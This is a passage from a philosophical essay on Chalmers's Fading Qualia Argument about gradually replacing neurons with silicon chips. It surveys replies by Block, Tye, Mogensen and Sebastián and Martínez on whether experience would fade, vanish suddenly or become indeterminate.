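Chalmers is right about this. His definition of functional organization covers the internal components and how they affect each other, and much happens inside a paralyzed patient's head that does not happen inside a comatose patient's. If we cut the wire to the lamp in the relay device described earlier, the two relays keep switching as before. From the outside, the device now looks the same as one whose relays have rusted solid, but the two devices are organized quite differently.

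Chalmers could therefore fairly set the paralysis outcome aside as an objection to invariance. In the version with chips, it even supports him in one respect, since a paralyzed patient whose mental life continued in silicon would show that experience does not need neurons. But if the laws of nature ensured that replacing a brain with chips always caused paralysis or some other failure of function, there would be no silicon isomorphs, and invariance would not threaten the identity theory.

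## Joe, the half-replaced person: accepting that experience fades

Searle's patient could not have been silently aware that her experience was shrinking, so if it did shrink, she failed to notice. Joe, the half-silicon man in the Fading Qualia Argument, also fails to notice that his experience has faded, which Chalmers finds too implausible to accept. An identity theorist can reply that Joe's experience really has faded, that he is wrong about it, and that predicting this does not count against a theory. Block (2023) gives the most detailed defence of this reply in *The Border Between Seeing and Thinking*.

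### The basketball game

Dave, who has a normal brain, is at a basketball game, watching players in bright red and yellow uniforms. Fans are shouting around him, he can smell junk food, and he has a throbbing headache. Robot, a silicon isomorph of Dave, is in the same situation and behaves the same way. The series of brains described earlier, in which chips replace neurons one at a time, connects the two. The argument has nine steps.

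1. Suppose that Robot has no experience at all, because it has chips in place of neurons.
2. Every brain in the series is a functional isomorph of Dave's, and each differs from the next by a single neuron.
3. Dave's experience is vivid and Robot has none, so somewhere in the series experience either goes from vivid to nothing at a single step or fades.
4. It does not vanish at a single step, because that would take a jump in the laws of nature unlike any we know.
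5. So somewhere in the middle there is a person, Joe, who is conscious but whose experience is much poorer than Dave's.
6. Joe says just what Dave says about his experience. If a judgment is a state with a certain causal role, he also judges what Dave judges.
7. So Joe is rational and attentive, and yet he is wrong about nearly everything he is experiencing.
8. Rational, attentive, conscious beings are not wrong about their experience on this scale.
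9. So there could be nobody like Joe, and Robot has experience after all.

Chalmers claims only that the last two steps are plausible. Even if they are correct, Robot's experience might still be blue where Dave's is red.

Chalmers does not claim to know what fading would be like. Joe's red might turn pink, grow faint, or darken almost to black. As an example, Chalmers supposes that Joe sees a tepid pink where Dave sees bright red, hears a distant rumble where Dave hears a roar, and has the mildest twinge where Dave has a headache. Many shades that look different to Dave look the same to Joe, because if all such distinctions lasted until one final moment and then disappeared together, experience would have vanished suddenly rather than faded. Yet Joe exclaims over the bright uniforms and complains about the noise. He can also sort the shades as well as Dave can, because his visual system still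 responds differently to different wavelengths.

An identity theorist might doubt that Joe would see pink. If seeing pink is itself a kind of neural activity, she has no reason to expect that removing some of the neurons involved in seeing red will produce it. Block mentions a similar doubt but sets it aside, accepting that Joe will be substantially wrong about his experience in one way or another. He is right to do so, because even if Joe saw the game in grey, or saw only half of it, he would still praise the colours.

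### Why Joe is hard to believe in

Chalmers says that in every case we know, conscious beings can judge their experience accurately unless they are distracted or irrational, and Joe is neither. Robot, if it feels nothing, is also wrong about its experience, but Chalmers finds that easier to accept because in a sense there would be nobody there to be wrong. The argument therefore needs Joe, who is conscious and can reason but is still, as Chalmers puts it, "utterly out of touch with his conscious experience".

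When experience fades in ordinary life, a person's functioning fades too, but Joe's functioning stays the same. Someone dropping off to sleep does not believe that he is wide awake and having intense experiences. A dog's experience of colour is poorer than ours, and so is its ability to tell colours apart. Chalmers also sets aside people who are blind but deny it, on the ground that their reasoning is impaired.

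Arguments that proceed by small steps have a bad reputation. A heap of sand is still a heap after you remove one grain, so by repeating the step you could "show" that a single grain is a heap. Chalmers answers that such arguments work by ignoring the continuum between heaps and non-heaps. He allows for a continuum between Dave and Robot and objects, on separate grounds, to what we would find in the middle of it. Mogensen points out that a slippery-slope argument would need the premise that if one brain in the series is conscious, so is the next. Chalmers does not use that premise, since he seems to allow that swapping one neuron could take someone from the faintest experience to none.

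This answer is sound. If Joe were no odder than a half-bald man, the argument would fail, since nobody thinks a half-bald man is impossible. But Chalmers objects to Joe's being wrong about his own experience, not to his being halfway through the replacement. Mogensen thinks vagueness raises a different problem for the argument, because it may be indeterminate whether anyone in the middle is conscious at all.

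If the argument works, it also applies to systems very different from silicon chips. Chalmers imagines replacing Dave's neurons one by one with tiny people, each doing the job of one neuron. The people then take over one another's tasks, keeping written records of each component's state, until one person does all the work using marks on paper. If the marks preserve the causal organization, he says, the same reasoning suggests that the whole system has experiences, in addition to those of the person doing the work. An identity theorist may find this harder to believe than Joe, which would give her a reason to reconsider why Joe seemed impossible.

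### Block's defence of Joe

Pautz and Stoljar, in their *Introduction* to *Blockheads!* (2019), a volume of essays on Block's work, describe Block as holding that experiences are identical with, or grounded in, biological states of the brain. He suspects that the brain's electrochemical character is what matters for experience. But he thinks that a machine with the right organization could have beliefs and intelligence without any biology. He can therefore agree that Joe is an intelligent man who believes he is seeing bright red.

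Block doubts that chips could do everything neurons do, but he assumes for the sake of argument that they can. He also agrees with Chalmers that losing one neuron would not end experience. But he rejects the claim that nobody in Joe's position could be so wrong about his own experience.

Block connects experience with biology partly because brains do not run on electrical signals alone. In the worm *C. elegans*, two neurons that run the length of the body fire when something touches the worm harshly, and the worm escapes. The same neurons also help the worm sense its posture and movement by releasing a chemical without firing. Somebody could simulate the chemical, but Block points out that a simulated rainstorm is not wet, and he thinks that simulated conscious processing may not be conscious. The rainstorm comparison suits Robot better than it suits the early brains in the series, where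 a chip's neighbours are neurons and it must supply them with real chemicals.

He imagines the surgeons replacing all the cell bodies first, and only then the axons and dendrites, the fibres that carry signals out of and into each cell. After the first stage, every cell body is a chip, but chemicals still flow across the gaps between cells. If the combination of electrical and chemical signalling is what matters, a patient at this point might still see the uniforms as brightly as ever, and become like Joe only in the second stage. On a biological theory, then, experience fades when the surgeons remove whatever feature of neurons the theory identifies as important, so it need not fade in proportion to the number of chips.

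Chalmers objects that Joe's case would imply a strong dissociation between consciousness and cognition. Block agrees, but thinks such a dissociation is possible and that calling the case counterintuitive is not an argument against it. In his book, Block argues that perception and thought differ in kind, with perception representing things somewhat as a picture does and thought somewhat as a sentence does. If so, it should be less surprising that one could change while the other stayed the same.

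The difference in kind is not enough for Block. Thought can fail to match perception when damage cuts the connection between them, but all of Joe's connections are intact. The parts of his brain that produce judgments receive exactly the signals that Dave's receive. Block has to say that Joe's judgments are false because the parts sending those signals have changed.

That is a coherent claim. Suppose someone fills a car's petrol tank with water. The float rises and the fuel gauge shows a full tank. The gauge, float and wiring all work, but the reading is false, because the gauge only ever responded to the level of the liquid and the tank used to hold petrol. Joe's introspection might likewise work as it always did and still mislead him.

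Block makes a similar point with a theory he does not take very seriously. Stuart Hameroff and Roger Penrose have proposed that consciousness depends on quantum processes in microtubules, tiny structures that help a cell keep its shape. If they were right, microtubule activity would cause Dave's reports of vivid red, and the reports would be accurate. Joe's chips have no microtubules, so his experience would be poorer, but he would give the same reports because the chips produce them in another way. Block is right that Hameroff and Penrose should not regard Joe as a refutation. If they had good evidence for their theory, they could accept Joe's mistake as one of its consequences.

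But the example also shows how much depends on having the evidence, and Block admits that his own theory is much vaguer. According to Pautz and Stoljar, he supports it by citing discoveries that neuroscientists could not leave out details they had hoped to ignore, such as the geometry of the connections between neurons and the fine timing of their signals. However, those details turned out to matter to how the mind works, so a good isomorph would have to copy them, and Chalmers can tell the surgeons to do that. The discoveries count against the view that a rough sketch of the brain's organization is enough, but they do not show whether experience depends on the finer organization or on the biology that carries it out.

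### Whether Joe is ill

Chalmers says that Joe has no "functional pathology", and much of the dispute is about this phrase. Block points out that experiences of pink normally enable people to judge that they are seeing something pink, but Joe judges that he is seeing bright red and would deny that he is seeing pink. Block asks why such a failure of introspection should not count as a pathology. Chalmers had written in 1995 that Joe's processes function as well as Chalmers's own, because the two of them are functionally isomorphic. Block replies that this is true only on a notion of functioning that leaves experience out, and that he sees no neutral reason to prefer that notion to one that includes it.

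In Chalmers's sense, someone is ill if the parts of her brain do not affect one another as a healthy person's do. Joe is well by this standard, and saying so is not circular because the story stipulates it. The problem is the generalization that everyone who is well in this sense is right about her experience. Chalmers bases it on the cases we know, but everyone in those cases has a brain with neurons and no chips. The same cases equally support a narrower generalization, restricted to people with such brains, which does not cover Joe. Chalmers can still prefer the broader one because it is simpler, but if his reason is that the material could not make any difference, he has assumed what he set out to show.

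Block accuses Chalmers of appealing to functionalism to defend functionalism. That is not quite fair, because Chalmers is defending the weaker principle of organizational invariance. But the accusation has some force when restated in terms of that principle.

Suppose we define illness in a way that suits Block, so that someone is ill if her experiences do not lead her to accurate judgments about them. Joe is then very ill. Block can fairly use this definition in reply to Chalmers, who asked us to suppose that Joe's experience had faded and that his introspection had therefore failed. But the definition does not explain why his introspection failed. It also makes it true by definition that healthy people are right about their experience, so that claim has no value as evidence.

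Block would prefer to define pathology by the mechanisms through which experience produces judgments, but this is less neutral than it may seem. We can see that surgeons have replaced half of Joe's brain with electronics without having any theory of consciousness. But a replacement isn't pathological if it works well, just as a woman whose artificial hip works well is not lame. To decide whether Joe's chips work well, we would have to know what the neurons were there to do. The chips pass on signals perfectly, but if the neurons also had to produce experience, the chips may not do the whole job. Whether they do is the question the argument was meant to settle, and neither side can settle it by defining "pathology".

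Chalmers could drop the word and list the conditions known to spoil introspection, such as distraction and self-deception. Block objects that leaving Joe's condition off the list begs the question. Nobody has ever examined a person like Joe, so we have no record of whether his introspection works. Block thinks it is a mistake to draw up the list by reflection alone. He mentions patients paralysed on one side who insist that they are moving an arm when they can see that it is still. He concedes that these patients are irrational in some respects, but he does not think a person must be irrational for her judgments to fail to match her experience.

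Mogensen calls Block's objection understandable and says that the argument's assumptions about introspection need a firmer basis. But he thinks something intuitively bizarre is going on in Joe's case, and he would not be surprised if somebody found a way to repair the argument. Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds*, also more or less endorses Block's objection. He still thinks the replacement story puts a lot of pressure on biological views once their defenders admit that the altered brain works in exactly the same way as the original, and he would rather not admit this.

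To repair the argument, one would have to explain why introspection is accurate in ordinary people in a way that also applies to chips. A functionalist about experience can do this, because on her view Joe has the experience that goes with his judgments. An identity theorist will say that Dave's judgments are accurate because the neural activity he is judging causes them, which implies that Joe lacks that experience. A repair therefore needs a reason to prefer the functionalist's explanation that does not assume functionalism.

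### Tye's version

The philosopher Michael Tye defended his own fading argument in "Homunculi Heads and Silicon Chips", a chapter of *Blockheads!*. He does not accept Chalmers's general conclusion about organization. He thinks a crowd of people linked by radio to do the work of a brain would feel nothing, but that a person who received silicon chips one at a time would feel just what she felt before, because she would keep her evolutionary history.

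Block replied in the same volume with "Fading Qualia: A Response to Michael Tye", which he later adapted for his 2023 book. He complains that Tye appeals to plausibility at every crucial point, and counts ten uses of the word or its variants. For instance, Tye finds it "difficult to swallow" that the patient at the end of the series could be fully rational and yet radically mistaken about his own phenomenal life. Chalmers was more cautious here, since his argument did not rely on the mistakes of a being that feels nothing. Block also thinks Chalmers's version is better because it draws on facts about introspection in known cases.

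He reports a related point that Adam Pautz made in an online discussion. Chalmers accepts that there are people like Joe in some possible worlds, where the laws of nature are different. The claim that there could be none in our world is therefore contingent, and it would be strange if somebody could establish a contingent truth just by thinking about it. Block considers this more of a problem for Tye than for Chalmers. But Chalmers can avoid this problem only by relying on observation, and so far everyone we have observed has had neurons.

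Tye also has an argument about the word "pain", which he takes to express a concept that always picks out a state with a certain feel. If the fully silicon patient feels nothing, her word "pain" must now pick out a state without a feel, so she has acquired a new concept. Yet she never learned a new meaning or decided to use the word differently. Tye says this would be puzzling, because no other new concept is introduced this way. He concludes that her concept, beliefs and feelings all stay the same throughout the surgery.

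Block's answer depends on the theory that phenomenal concepts, which we use to think of an experience by having or recalling it, include some sort of sample of the experience itself. Dave, Joe and Robot have different samples, and if Robot feels nothing, its sample is of nothing. Block accepts that nobody has acquired a concept in this way before, which seems reasonable because nobody has had their neurons replaced.

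But the answer fits poorly with the rest of Block's case. If the concept Joe expresses by "bright red" includes a sample of his own faded experience, he may well be right when he applies it to that experience. Block had earlier decided to ignore the possibility that Joe's words differ in meaning from Dave's. If he took it seriously, he might not have to say that Joe is mistaken.

### Hill, McLaughlin and Polger

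Strict identity theorists have had less to say about Joe than Block has. Hill's encyclopedia entry and Polger's paper on Smart take no position on him, and Block cites neither of them in his discussion of fading. McLaughlin comes closer in "Could an Android Be Sentient?", his chapter in *Blockheads!*, which discusses Commander Data, an android from *Star Trek*. Block uses the name for a being with a silicon brain that matches us in every way commonsense psychology describes. McLaughlin argues that we would have a positive reason to think Data conscious only if matching us in those ways were enough for consciousness. He denies that it is, and takes Data's very different physical make-up as a basic reason to deny that Data is conscious.

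This reasoning is hard to apply to the replacement series. Data need only match us at the coarse level of commonsense psychology, whereas Robot matches Dave neuron by neuron. Data was also never human, so McLaughlin does not have to describe the experience of a half-silicon predecessor. Half of Joe's brain is like an ordinary person's and half is like an android's, so an argument from physical difference supports two conflicting answers about his experience.

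They have published no verdict on Joe, but their theories imply one. McLaughlin must accept much the same view of Joe as Block does, that he has Dave's beliefs but not Dave's experience. An identity theorist about every kind of mental state may seem to have an easier time, because on her view replacing Joe's neurons weakens his beliefs too, and if he only half believes that he sees bright red, he is not so badly mistaken.

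This does not help her, because the surgeons can replace the sensory areas of Joe's brain first and leave the areas involved in judgment and reasoning alone. The neurons in those areas still fire just as Dave's do. By her own theory, Joe then has a complete, ordinary neural belief that he is seeing bright red, and that belief is false.

### What it costs to accept Joe

People often misjudge particular experiences. A nervous dental patient may take the vibration of the drill for pain, then realize, when she attends to it, that it does not hurt. Joe's mistake, by contrast, covers sight, hearing, smell and pain together, and attending does not help him correct it. When he looks harder at the uniforms, he goes through the same process as Dave does and concludes that they are as bright as ever. He also passes every test of colour vision that Dave passes.

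Suppose a neuroscientist shows Joe a scan of his brain, chips included, and tells him that his experience has faded. He will react as Dave would if she showed Dave the same scan and told him it was his own. If Joe is not an identity theorist, he will examine his experience, find nothing missing, and take this as evidence against the theory. If he is a convinced identity theorist, he may infer that his experience is dim, and he will be right. But he will know this only in the way a person might learn from a blood test that they have an illness with no symptoms. Dave, believing Joe's scan was his own, would draw the same conclusion for the same reasons and be wrong.

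Block accepts that there is no precedent for unreliability on this scale. He compares it with Bertrand Russell's idea that the world might have come into existence a moment ago, with misleading evidence of a past. A text message Block sent to remind himself that he had run out of milk would then be evidence of milk that never existed. He says the idea is absurd, but that this does not show it is impossible. Block concedes too much with this comparison. Chalmers had used almost the same example in 1995 to make the opposite point, that a hypothesis can be possible and still not deserve to be taken seriously.

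Block could have made a stronger claim for Joe. Nothing we know would explain a world that began a moment ago with false traces of a past, but if experience depends on biology, the surgery explains why Joe is wrong about his own experience. Joe's case is therefore as credible as the biological theory. An identity theorist who has good independent evidence for her theory can accept it as a surprising result. Her position is weaker if her only evidence is that certain neural states and certain experiences occur together in ordinary people, because in ordinary people the same experiences also occur together with a certain functional organization. Block's reply removes an argument that the organization is what matters, but gives her no new reason to think that the neurons are.

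She also has to keep trusting ordinary people's reports, since neuroscientists rely on them to find out which neural states go with which experiences. She can do so consistently because she thinks ordinary people's experiences cause their reports. But she must say that almost all of Joe's reports are wrong, even though he gives the same ones with the same care. If a nurse asks about his headache, he will say it is throbbing. On this view he has only a slight twinge, though he is neither lying nor confused, and no question the nurse could ask would reveal the difference.

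## The same series without a fading stage: vague boundaries and sudden loss

Block accepts that Joe is wrong about almost everything he experiences. An identity theorist who finds this incredible can try to show that there is nobody like Joe between Dave and Robot, even if Robot feels nothing. Chalmers thought she could do this only by saying that experience stops abruptly at a single step. Mogensen has since described the series with neither a fading stage nor any particular step at which experience stops.

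### Chalmers's case against a sudden end

If experience stopped at one step, replacing a single neuron would end the colours, the noise and the headache all at once. Chalmers adds that surgeons who switched back and forth between that neuron and its chip could make the whole field of experience blink on and off. The laws of nature would have to contain "brute discontinuities" unlike any we have found elsewhere. The cut-off point would also be arbitrary, since there is no reason to put it at 50 per cent neurons rather than 25 per cent. The surgeons could also replace the critical neuron bit by bit, until Dave's entire experience of the game depended on a few molecules.

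Small causes sometimes have large effects, as when one more kilogram snaps a beam. Chalmers replies that the quantity that changes in such systems still passes through the values in between, so by analogy consciousness would fade rather than vanish suddenly. These systems are also sensitive because many gradual processes act together. In every fundamental law we know, one quantity depends continuously on another, and he sees no way for continuous processes to combine into a discontinuous jump.

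The blinking is the least troubling part of this. Mogensen points to evidence that ordinary experience may consist of separate frames with gaps between them. If it does, we would not expect to notice the gaps, because we would not be conscious during them.

Sudden changes in nature are a poor model for Dave's case, however. Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Borderline consciousness, when it's neither determinately true nor determinately false*, observes that when water freezes, many of its properties change together. You can cut a block out of it or rest a coin on it. In the replacement series, nothing else would change along with Dave's experience, because each chip does what its neuron did. If his experience ended at the forty-billionth chip, he would go on praising the uniforms without a pause. A gradual loss would leave no trace in his behavior either, so this objection applies only to someone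 who defends a sudden loss by comparing it with freezing.

The complaint about laws has less force against a strict identity theorist than against a dualist. A dualist needs a law that produces experience when enough neurons are present and stops producing it when one more is replaced. The identity theorist needs no such law, because she thinks pain simply is N. For her, asking where in the series the pain stops is asking where the activity stops being N, much like asking where a village stops and the countryside begins. Mogensen's reply depends on taking this kind of question seriously.

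### Bronze into gold

Mogensen starts from a theory on which consciousness is a certain organization of neural tissue, much as water is liquid H<sub>2</sub>O and not any other clear, drinkable stuff. He also points to evidence that a conscious experience involves what the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene calls "a coherent brain-scale assembly", in which groups of neurons all over the brain synchronize their activity and jointly represent one scene. Dehaene sees no reason why a simulation of this architecture should not be conscious, so the requirement of neural tissue is Mogensen's addition.

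1. Dave's experience of the game, E, is a brain-wide pattern of neural activity, N.
2. Any experience that differs from E in character is a different brain-wide pattern.
3. The overall pattern of activity stays the same from Dave to Robot, and only the material changes.
4. So if anyone in the series has a brain-wide pattern of neural activity at all, it is N.
5. It is vague how much of the active matter must be neural before the pattern counts as brain activity.
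6. So in the middle of the series it is indeterminate whether Joe has N, and determinate that he has no other pattern of the right kind.
7. So it is indeterminate whether Joe has Dave's vivid experience, and determinate that he has no other experience.

It follows that it is indeterminate whether Joe is having any experience. By the end of the series, Robot determinately has none.

Mogensen compares this with a bronze statue of Aristotle whose admirers replace tiny pieces of it with gold, keeping its shape, until no bronze is left. At some point it is indeterminate whether there is still a bronze of Aristotle, but at no point is there a bronze of Plato or anyone else. The admirers change what the statue is made of without changing whom it depicts. Similarly, the surgeons never turn a pattern for bright red into a pattern for pink.

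The person Chalmers described, who sees pink and hears a distant rumble, is therefore not in the series. Mogensen notes that the reply is also open to anyone who ties consciousness to living matter in general rather than to neurons, because it is equally vague how much of Joe must be alive for him as a whole to count as biological.

### Truth without a cut-off

To see how experience could be lost without being lost at any particular step, suppose for illustration that people could reasonably draw the line for "brain activity" at 70, 60, 50, 40 or 30 per cent neurons. According to supervaluationism, a leading theory of vagueness, a sentence is true if it is true wherever we could reasonably draw the line, and false if it is false wherever we could reasonably draw it. Otherwise it is neither true nor false, which philosophers call a truth-value gap.

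| Neurons left | Lines on which this person has Dave's experience | "This person has Dave's experience" |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | All five | True |
| 65% | Four | Neither |
| 55% | Three | Neither |
| 45% | Two | Neither |
| 35% | One | Neither |
| 0% | None | False |

Someone might claim that the person with 55 per cent has Dave's experience and the person with 45 per cent does not. That claim is true if we draw the line at 50 per cent and false if we draw it anywhere else, so it is not true. The same holds for every other pair of neighbours in the table, and it would hold even if neighbours differed by a single neuron. Experience does not vanish suddenly, in the sense that there is no step at which we can truly say it vanished.

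Some theories of vagueness also allow degrees of truth, and a supervaluationist can say that a sentence is truer the more lines make it true. On this view, "this person has Dave's experience" becomes gradually less true with each row, but the red does not become gradually less bright. Mogensen distinguishes this from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's earlier suggestion that Joe's experience has the same quality as Dave's but there is less of it, just as there is less pain when fewer people are in pain. Mogensen objects that Bostrom's suggestion only postpones the difficulty, because Robot is conscious if the quality stays the same all the way, and experience vanishes suddenly if the quality stays the same only until the last step.

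The table also shows why Joe is no longer so strange. Wherever the line is drawn, he either has Dave's full experience and is right about it, or has no experience, and there is nobody to be wrong. Drawing the line in a different place never makes him a conscious person who is mistaken about what he sees, which is what Chalmers found so hard to believe. Joe may still be wrong to insist that he is definitely conscious. Mogensen sees no problem with this, since anyone who rejects invariance already accepts that Robot makes a similar mistake. He adds that Joe breaks no rule drawn from known cases, because none of them is uncontroversially a case of indeterminate consciousness. Block defended Joe in a similar way, but the error he had to defend was much larger.

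Supervaluationism has an awkward consequence, which Mogensen acknowledges. Wherever we draw the line, experience stops at some step, so on this view the sentence "there is a step at which experience stops" is true, even though no sentence that names the step is true. A reader who objects to any sudden end to experience will get little reassurance from the lack of a particular step at which it happens. Mogensen replies with an argument that he also offers to people who believe in hidden boundaries.

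### Whether consciousness can have borderline cases

Many philosophers, including Chalmers and Searle, have the intuition that a creature is either conscious or not. If someone tells us that Joe is a borderline case, we want to know what it is like to be him. If it is like anything at all, he is conscious, and otherwise he is not.

Schwitzgebel thinks it is unfair to ask us to imagine what a borderline conscious state is like, because there is nothing it is determinately like to be in one. He compares this to looking for borderline cases of baldness through a filter that shows only people who are definitely bald. The filter would hide the borderline cases even though they exist.

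His positive argument begins from four options: nothing is conscious, everything is, there is a sharp line between conscious and nonconscious things, or there are borderline cases. He finds the first two very hard to believe. He argues against a sharp line by pointing out that most scientific theories explain consciousness by features that come in degrees, such as how widely the brain shares information or how flexibly an animal learns. A sharp line could still separate no consciousness from a tiny speck of it, but only very simple systems would have just a speck. Even a lizard has complex eyesight, and if it sees anything it presumably sees more than that. If we counted systems simple enough to have only a speck, we would be close to saying that everything is conscious. Chalmers reasoned in this direction in 1996 and ended up taking seriously the idea that a thermostat has experiences.

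Michael Antony and Jonathan Simon argue that if "conscious" were vague, competent speakers could describe a borderline case, and that nobody can. Schwitzgebel replies that our failure to describe one may only show how limited our concept is. People in 1500 might well have thought that there were intermediate cases between lead and gold, and that living things had a sharp boundary. They would have had it nearly backwards, although their words still referred to gold and to life.

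Evolution also seems to support the existence of borderline cases. *Gradualism and the Evolution of Experience* (2021) considers the view that experience is cognition felt from the inside, and finds that it fits naturally with experience beginning gradually, as sensing, memory and the control of behavior develop. But this gives Mogensen only limited support. If a snail is a borderline case, that may be because much less happens inside a snail than inside a person, whereas everything that happens in Dave's brain has a counterpart in Joe's. Borderline cases in nature would show that consciousness can be vague, but not that it can become vague through a change of material alone.

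The identity theorist has to rely on her own theory for that. If experience is brain activity, and what counts as brain activity is vague, it is no surprise if what counts as experience is vague too. Mogensen concludes that insisting on a sharp boundary comes close to begging the question against her, and he is right that Chalmers cannot use a sharp boundary as a neutral premise. Someone who has not yet chosen a theory may still give some weight to the intuition that the boundary is sharp. Once we have counted a man's hairs, there is nothing more to find out about whether he is bald, but even after we have counted all of Joe's neurons and chips, it seems there must be something more to find out about whether his head hurts.

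An identity theorist has to deny that there is anything more. She already says the same about Dave, whose headache is not a further fact beyond his neural activity, so Joe's case does not commit her to anything new. She can also attribute the intuition to our concepts, as McLaughlin does with the gap between mind and brain. Attending to a headache gives no hint that neurons are involved, let alone how many are needed.

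Papineau accepts a different kind of indeterminacy, over whether experience is a strictly physical property or a more structural one. Schwitzgebel illustrates it with Papineau's own example of a traditional Inuit word for whale oil. Suppose traders introduced a petroleum product that looked and worked just like whale oil. There might be no answer to whether the old word applied to it, even though nobody had gradually removed anything from the whale oil. A chemical kind and a practical kind were equally good candidates for what the word had meant all along. If "conscious" is like this, Robot would be an uncertain case too, along with those in the middle of the series, because he has the structure but lacks the neurons. Papineau can therefore decline to grant the starting assumption of Chalmers's argument, that Robot feels nothing, but he also has to give up the claim that invariance is false.

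### If every vague word has a hidden boundary

Epistemicists hold that vague words have exact boundaries which nobody can know. On their view, one particular hair makes the difference between being bald and not being bald, and one particular neuron must make the difference between brain activity and something else. In Mogensen's account of the series, experience goes from completely vivid to nothing when the surgeons replace that neuron. He can't avoid a sudden loss here, so he argues that it is not absurd.

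He asks us to imagine writing the sentence "Teru is wearing brightly colored yellow socks" over and over down a page, pressing more lightly each time, until the pencil leaves no mark. The writing gets fainter, but every sentence, including the last, describes equally bright socks. The step from that last sentence to a blank line is a tiny change in pencil pressure, but it removes all of the sentence's meaning.

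Experiences also represent things. Part of Dave's experience represents a yellow triangle on a player's shirt, though the experience itself is presumably neither yellow nor triangular. So the thing that does the representing, which philosophers call the vehicle, might deteriorate as chips replace neurons while the bright yellow it represents stays the same. When the vehicle fails, the yellow disappears.

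Mogensen also has to explain why Joe does not notice that the vehicle of his experience is worn out. He draws on an observation that goes back to G. E. Moore in 1903, that if you try to attend to your experience of a blue sky, you find yourself attending to the blue of the sky. Some philosophers say we can never attend to any other feature of an experience, but Mogensen assumes only that doing so is rare or difficult. Joe is then right about everything he can easily attend to, and his failure to notice the worn-out vehicle is hardly more remarkable than Dave's failure to notice his own neurons.

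The pencilled sentence shows that a very small step can remove something rich all at once, which weakens Chalmers's appeal to absurdity. It helps less with his complaint that the cut-off would be arbitrary, because the pencil marks get weaker, making the sentence harder to read, whereas the signals in Joe's head are as strong at the last conscious stage as at the start. The next stage differs only in that the whole no longer counts as a brain. An epistemicist already believes that one hair can settle whether a man is bald, but she probably does not think that this matters much. Here she has to believe that one neuron, no more important than its neighbours, settles whether a man is in agony.

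### Replacing the visual neurons first

Nothing so far has depended on the order of the surgery. Suppose the surgeons replace all and only the neurons that encode visual information. Most people would expect an identity theorist to say that Joe still hears the crowd and has his headache, but sees nothing. If she says this, Joe is a conscious and rational man who wrongly believes he can see the game, and Chalmers's argument is as strong as before.

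The statue analogy does not help here, because if the admirers replace the whole head with gold, the result is clearly a bronze body with a gold head. Mogensen needs another assumption, which he calls neural holism, to stop us from describing Joe in the same way, as a man with neural hearing and silicon sight. According to neural holism, the part of the brain's activity that encodes sound produces an experience of sound only as part of a brain-wide pattern of neural activity.

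Given neural holism, what Joe hears depends on whether the whole pattern still counts as brain activity. If it does, Joe has Dave's entire experience, including the sights. If it does not, he has no experience, even though his hearing neurons fire exactly as Dave's do. If it is indeterminate whether the whole counts, it is also indeterminate whether he has any part of Dave's experience. There is no case in which he hears the game without seeing it.

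Mogensen explains why this doesn't imply that people who lose their sight through damage to the visual cortex also lose their hearing. Their remaining neurons belong to a brain-wide pattern that represents the world without any visual information, and that pattern is entirely neural. Joe's remaining neurons belong to a pattern that includes visual information, some of it carried by silicon, so one can question whether that pattern is brain activity.

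Mogensen's case for neural holism rests on phenomenal holism, the view that the parts of someone's experience are conscious only because the whole is. On this view, the experience of the crowd's sound is something like a wave, which is only a disturbance in the water and cannot exist without it. Defenders of phenomenal holism argue that it explains why everything a person experiences at one moment belongs to a single overall experience. A biological theorist could naturally say that whole experiences are brain-wide patterns. If they are, and if their parts are parts of those patterns, neural holism follows. Chalmers is badly placed to object to phenomenal holism, since he accepts it with some reservations and defended it with the philosopher Tim Bayne in 2003.

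Some of the best reasons for rejecting holism come from theories on which activity confined to the back of the brain is enough for visual experience. Such activity need not be available for report, so these theories suggest that what healthy people experience can differ from what they judge they experience. That undermines the premise that made Joe's error incredible. Mogensen allows that there may be a way out, since Geoffrey Lee has argued against holism without relying on any local theory. Until someone develops one, the Fading Qualia Argument is in trouble whether its defender accepts or rejects holism.

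An identity theorist may not like neural holism much more than Chalmers's conclusion. If the visual neurons are only a modest part of the brain, the whole presumably still counts as brain activity after the surgeons replace them. Joe would then see the red uniforms with a silicon visual cortex. A theorist who identifies seeing red with a kind of activity in certain visual neurons must reject this, because Joe no longer has those neurons. Neural holism suits someone who identifies whole experiences with brain-wide patterns and accepts that chips can contribute to them. Block, the best-known defender of a biological theory, accepts something close to a local theory of vision, so he cannot use Mogensen's reply.

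### An equation for sudden loss

Another way to defend a sudden end is to show that Chalmers was wrong about gradual causes. Sebastián and Martínez (2024) argue in *Gradualism, bifurcation and fading qualia* that philosophers pay too much attention to how a system changes from instant to instant. The state in which the system settles often matters more, and an extremely small change in the underlying conditions can alter that state abruptly. Mathematicians call this abrupt change a bifurcation.

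Their example is the equation

dH/dt = LH + H³ − H⁵

where H measures how vivid a person's experience is, L corresponds to the number of active neurons, and dH/dt is the rate at which H changes over time. (The scale for L is arbitrary, so it can be negative.) Experience settles where dH/dt is zero. When L is 0, this happens at H = 1, since 1³ − 1⁵ = 0. If H slips to 0.9 the right-hand side is about +0.14, so H rises again, and if H climbs to 1.1 it is about −0.28, so H falls back.

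L would decrease if surgeons replaced neurons one at a time. H = 0 is a settled value for every L, and the other settled values satisfy H² = (1 ± √(1 + 4L))/2. A person who starts out with vivid experience will stay at the value given by the plus sign.

| L | Settled vividness H |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| −0.10 | 0.94 |
| −0.20 | 0.85 |
| −0.25 | 0.71 |
| −0.26 | 0 |

When L is below −0.25, the number under the square root is negative, and the only solution left is H = 0. A person whose experience was still about 70 per cent as vivid as Dave's loses all of it after one more tiny reduction in L. No brain in the series settles at H = 0.5 or 0.2, values we would expect for Joe.

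Mogensen has several objections. Sebastián and Martínez give no reason to think that vividness obeys an equation like this one, beyond saying that we should not assume otherwise. H still has to pass through every value between 0.71 and 0 on its way down, so the dependence is as continuous as Chalmers said. The equation also doesn't show that the fall is fast in any ordinary sense, because it doesn't specify how long a unit of time is. The fall begins slowly. At L = −0.26, the rate is only about −0.007 when H = 0.71, but about −0.05, seven times as great, when H = 0.4. Throughout the fall, there is somebody whose experience is dim but who says that it is bright.

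The stability of a given level of vividness does change abruptly. Mogensen grants this, but says that stability is arguably not the kind of quantity Chalmers meant. He considers whether consciousness could depend on whether some variable is stable instead of on its size. The variable could not be H, since anyone whose experience has some vividness is conscious, whether or not that vividness will last, and he can't see what else it would be.

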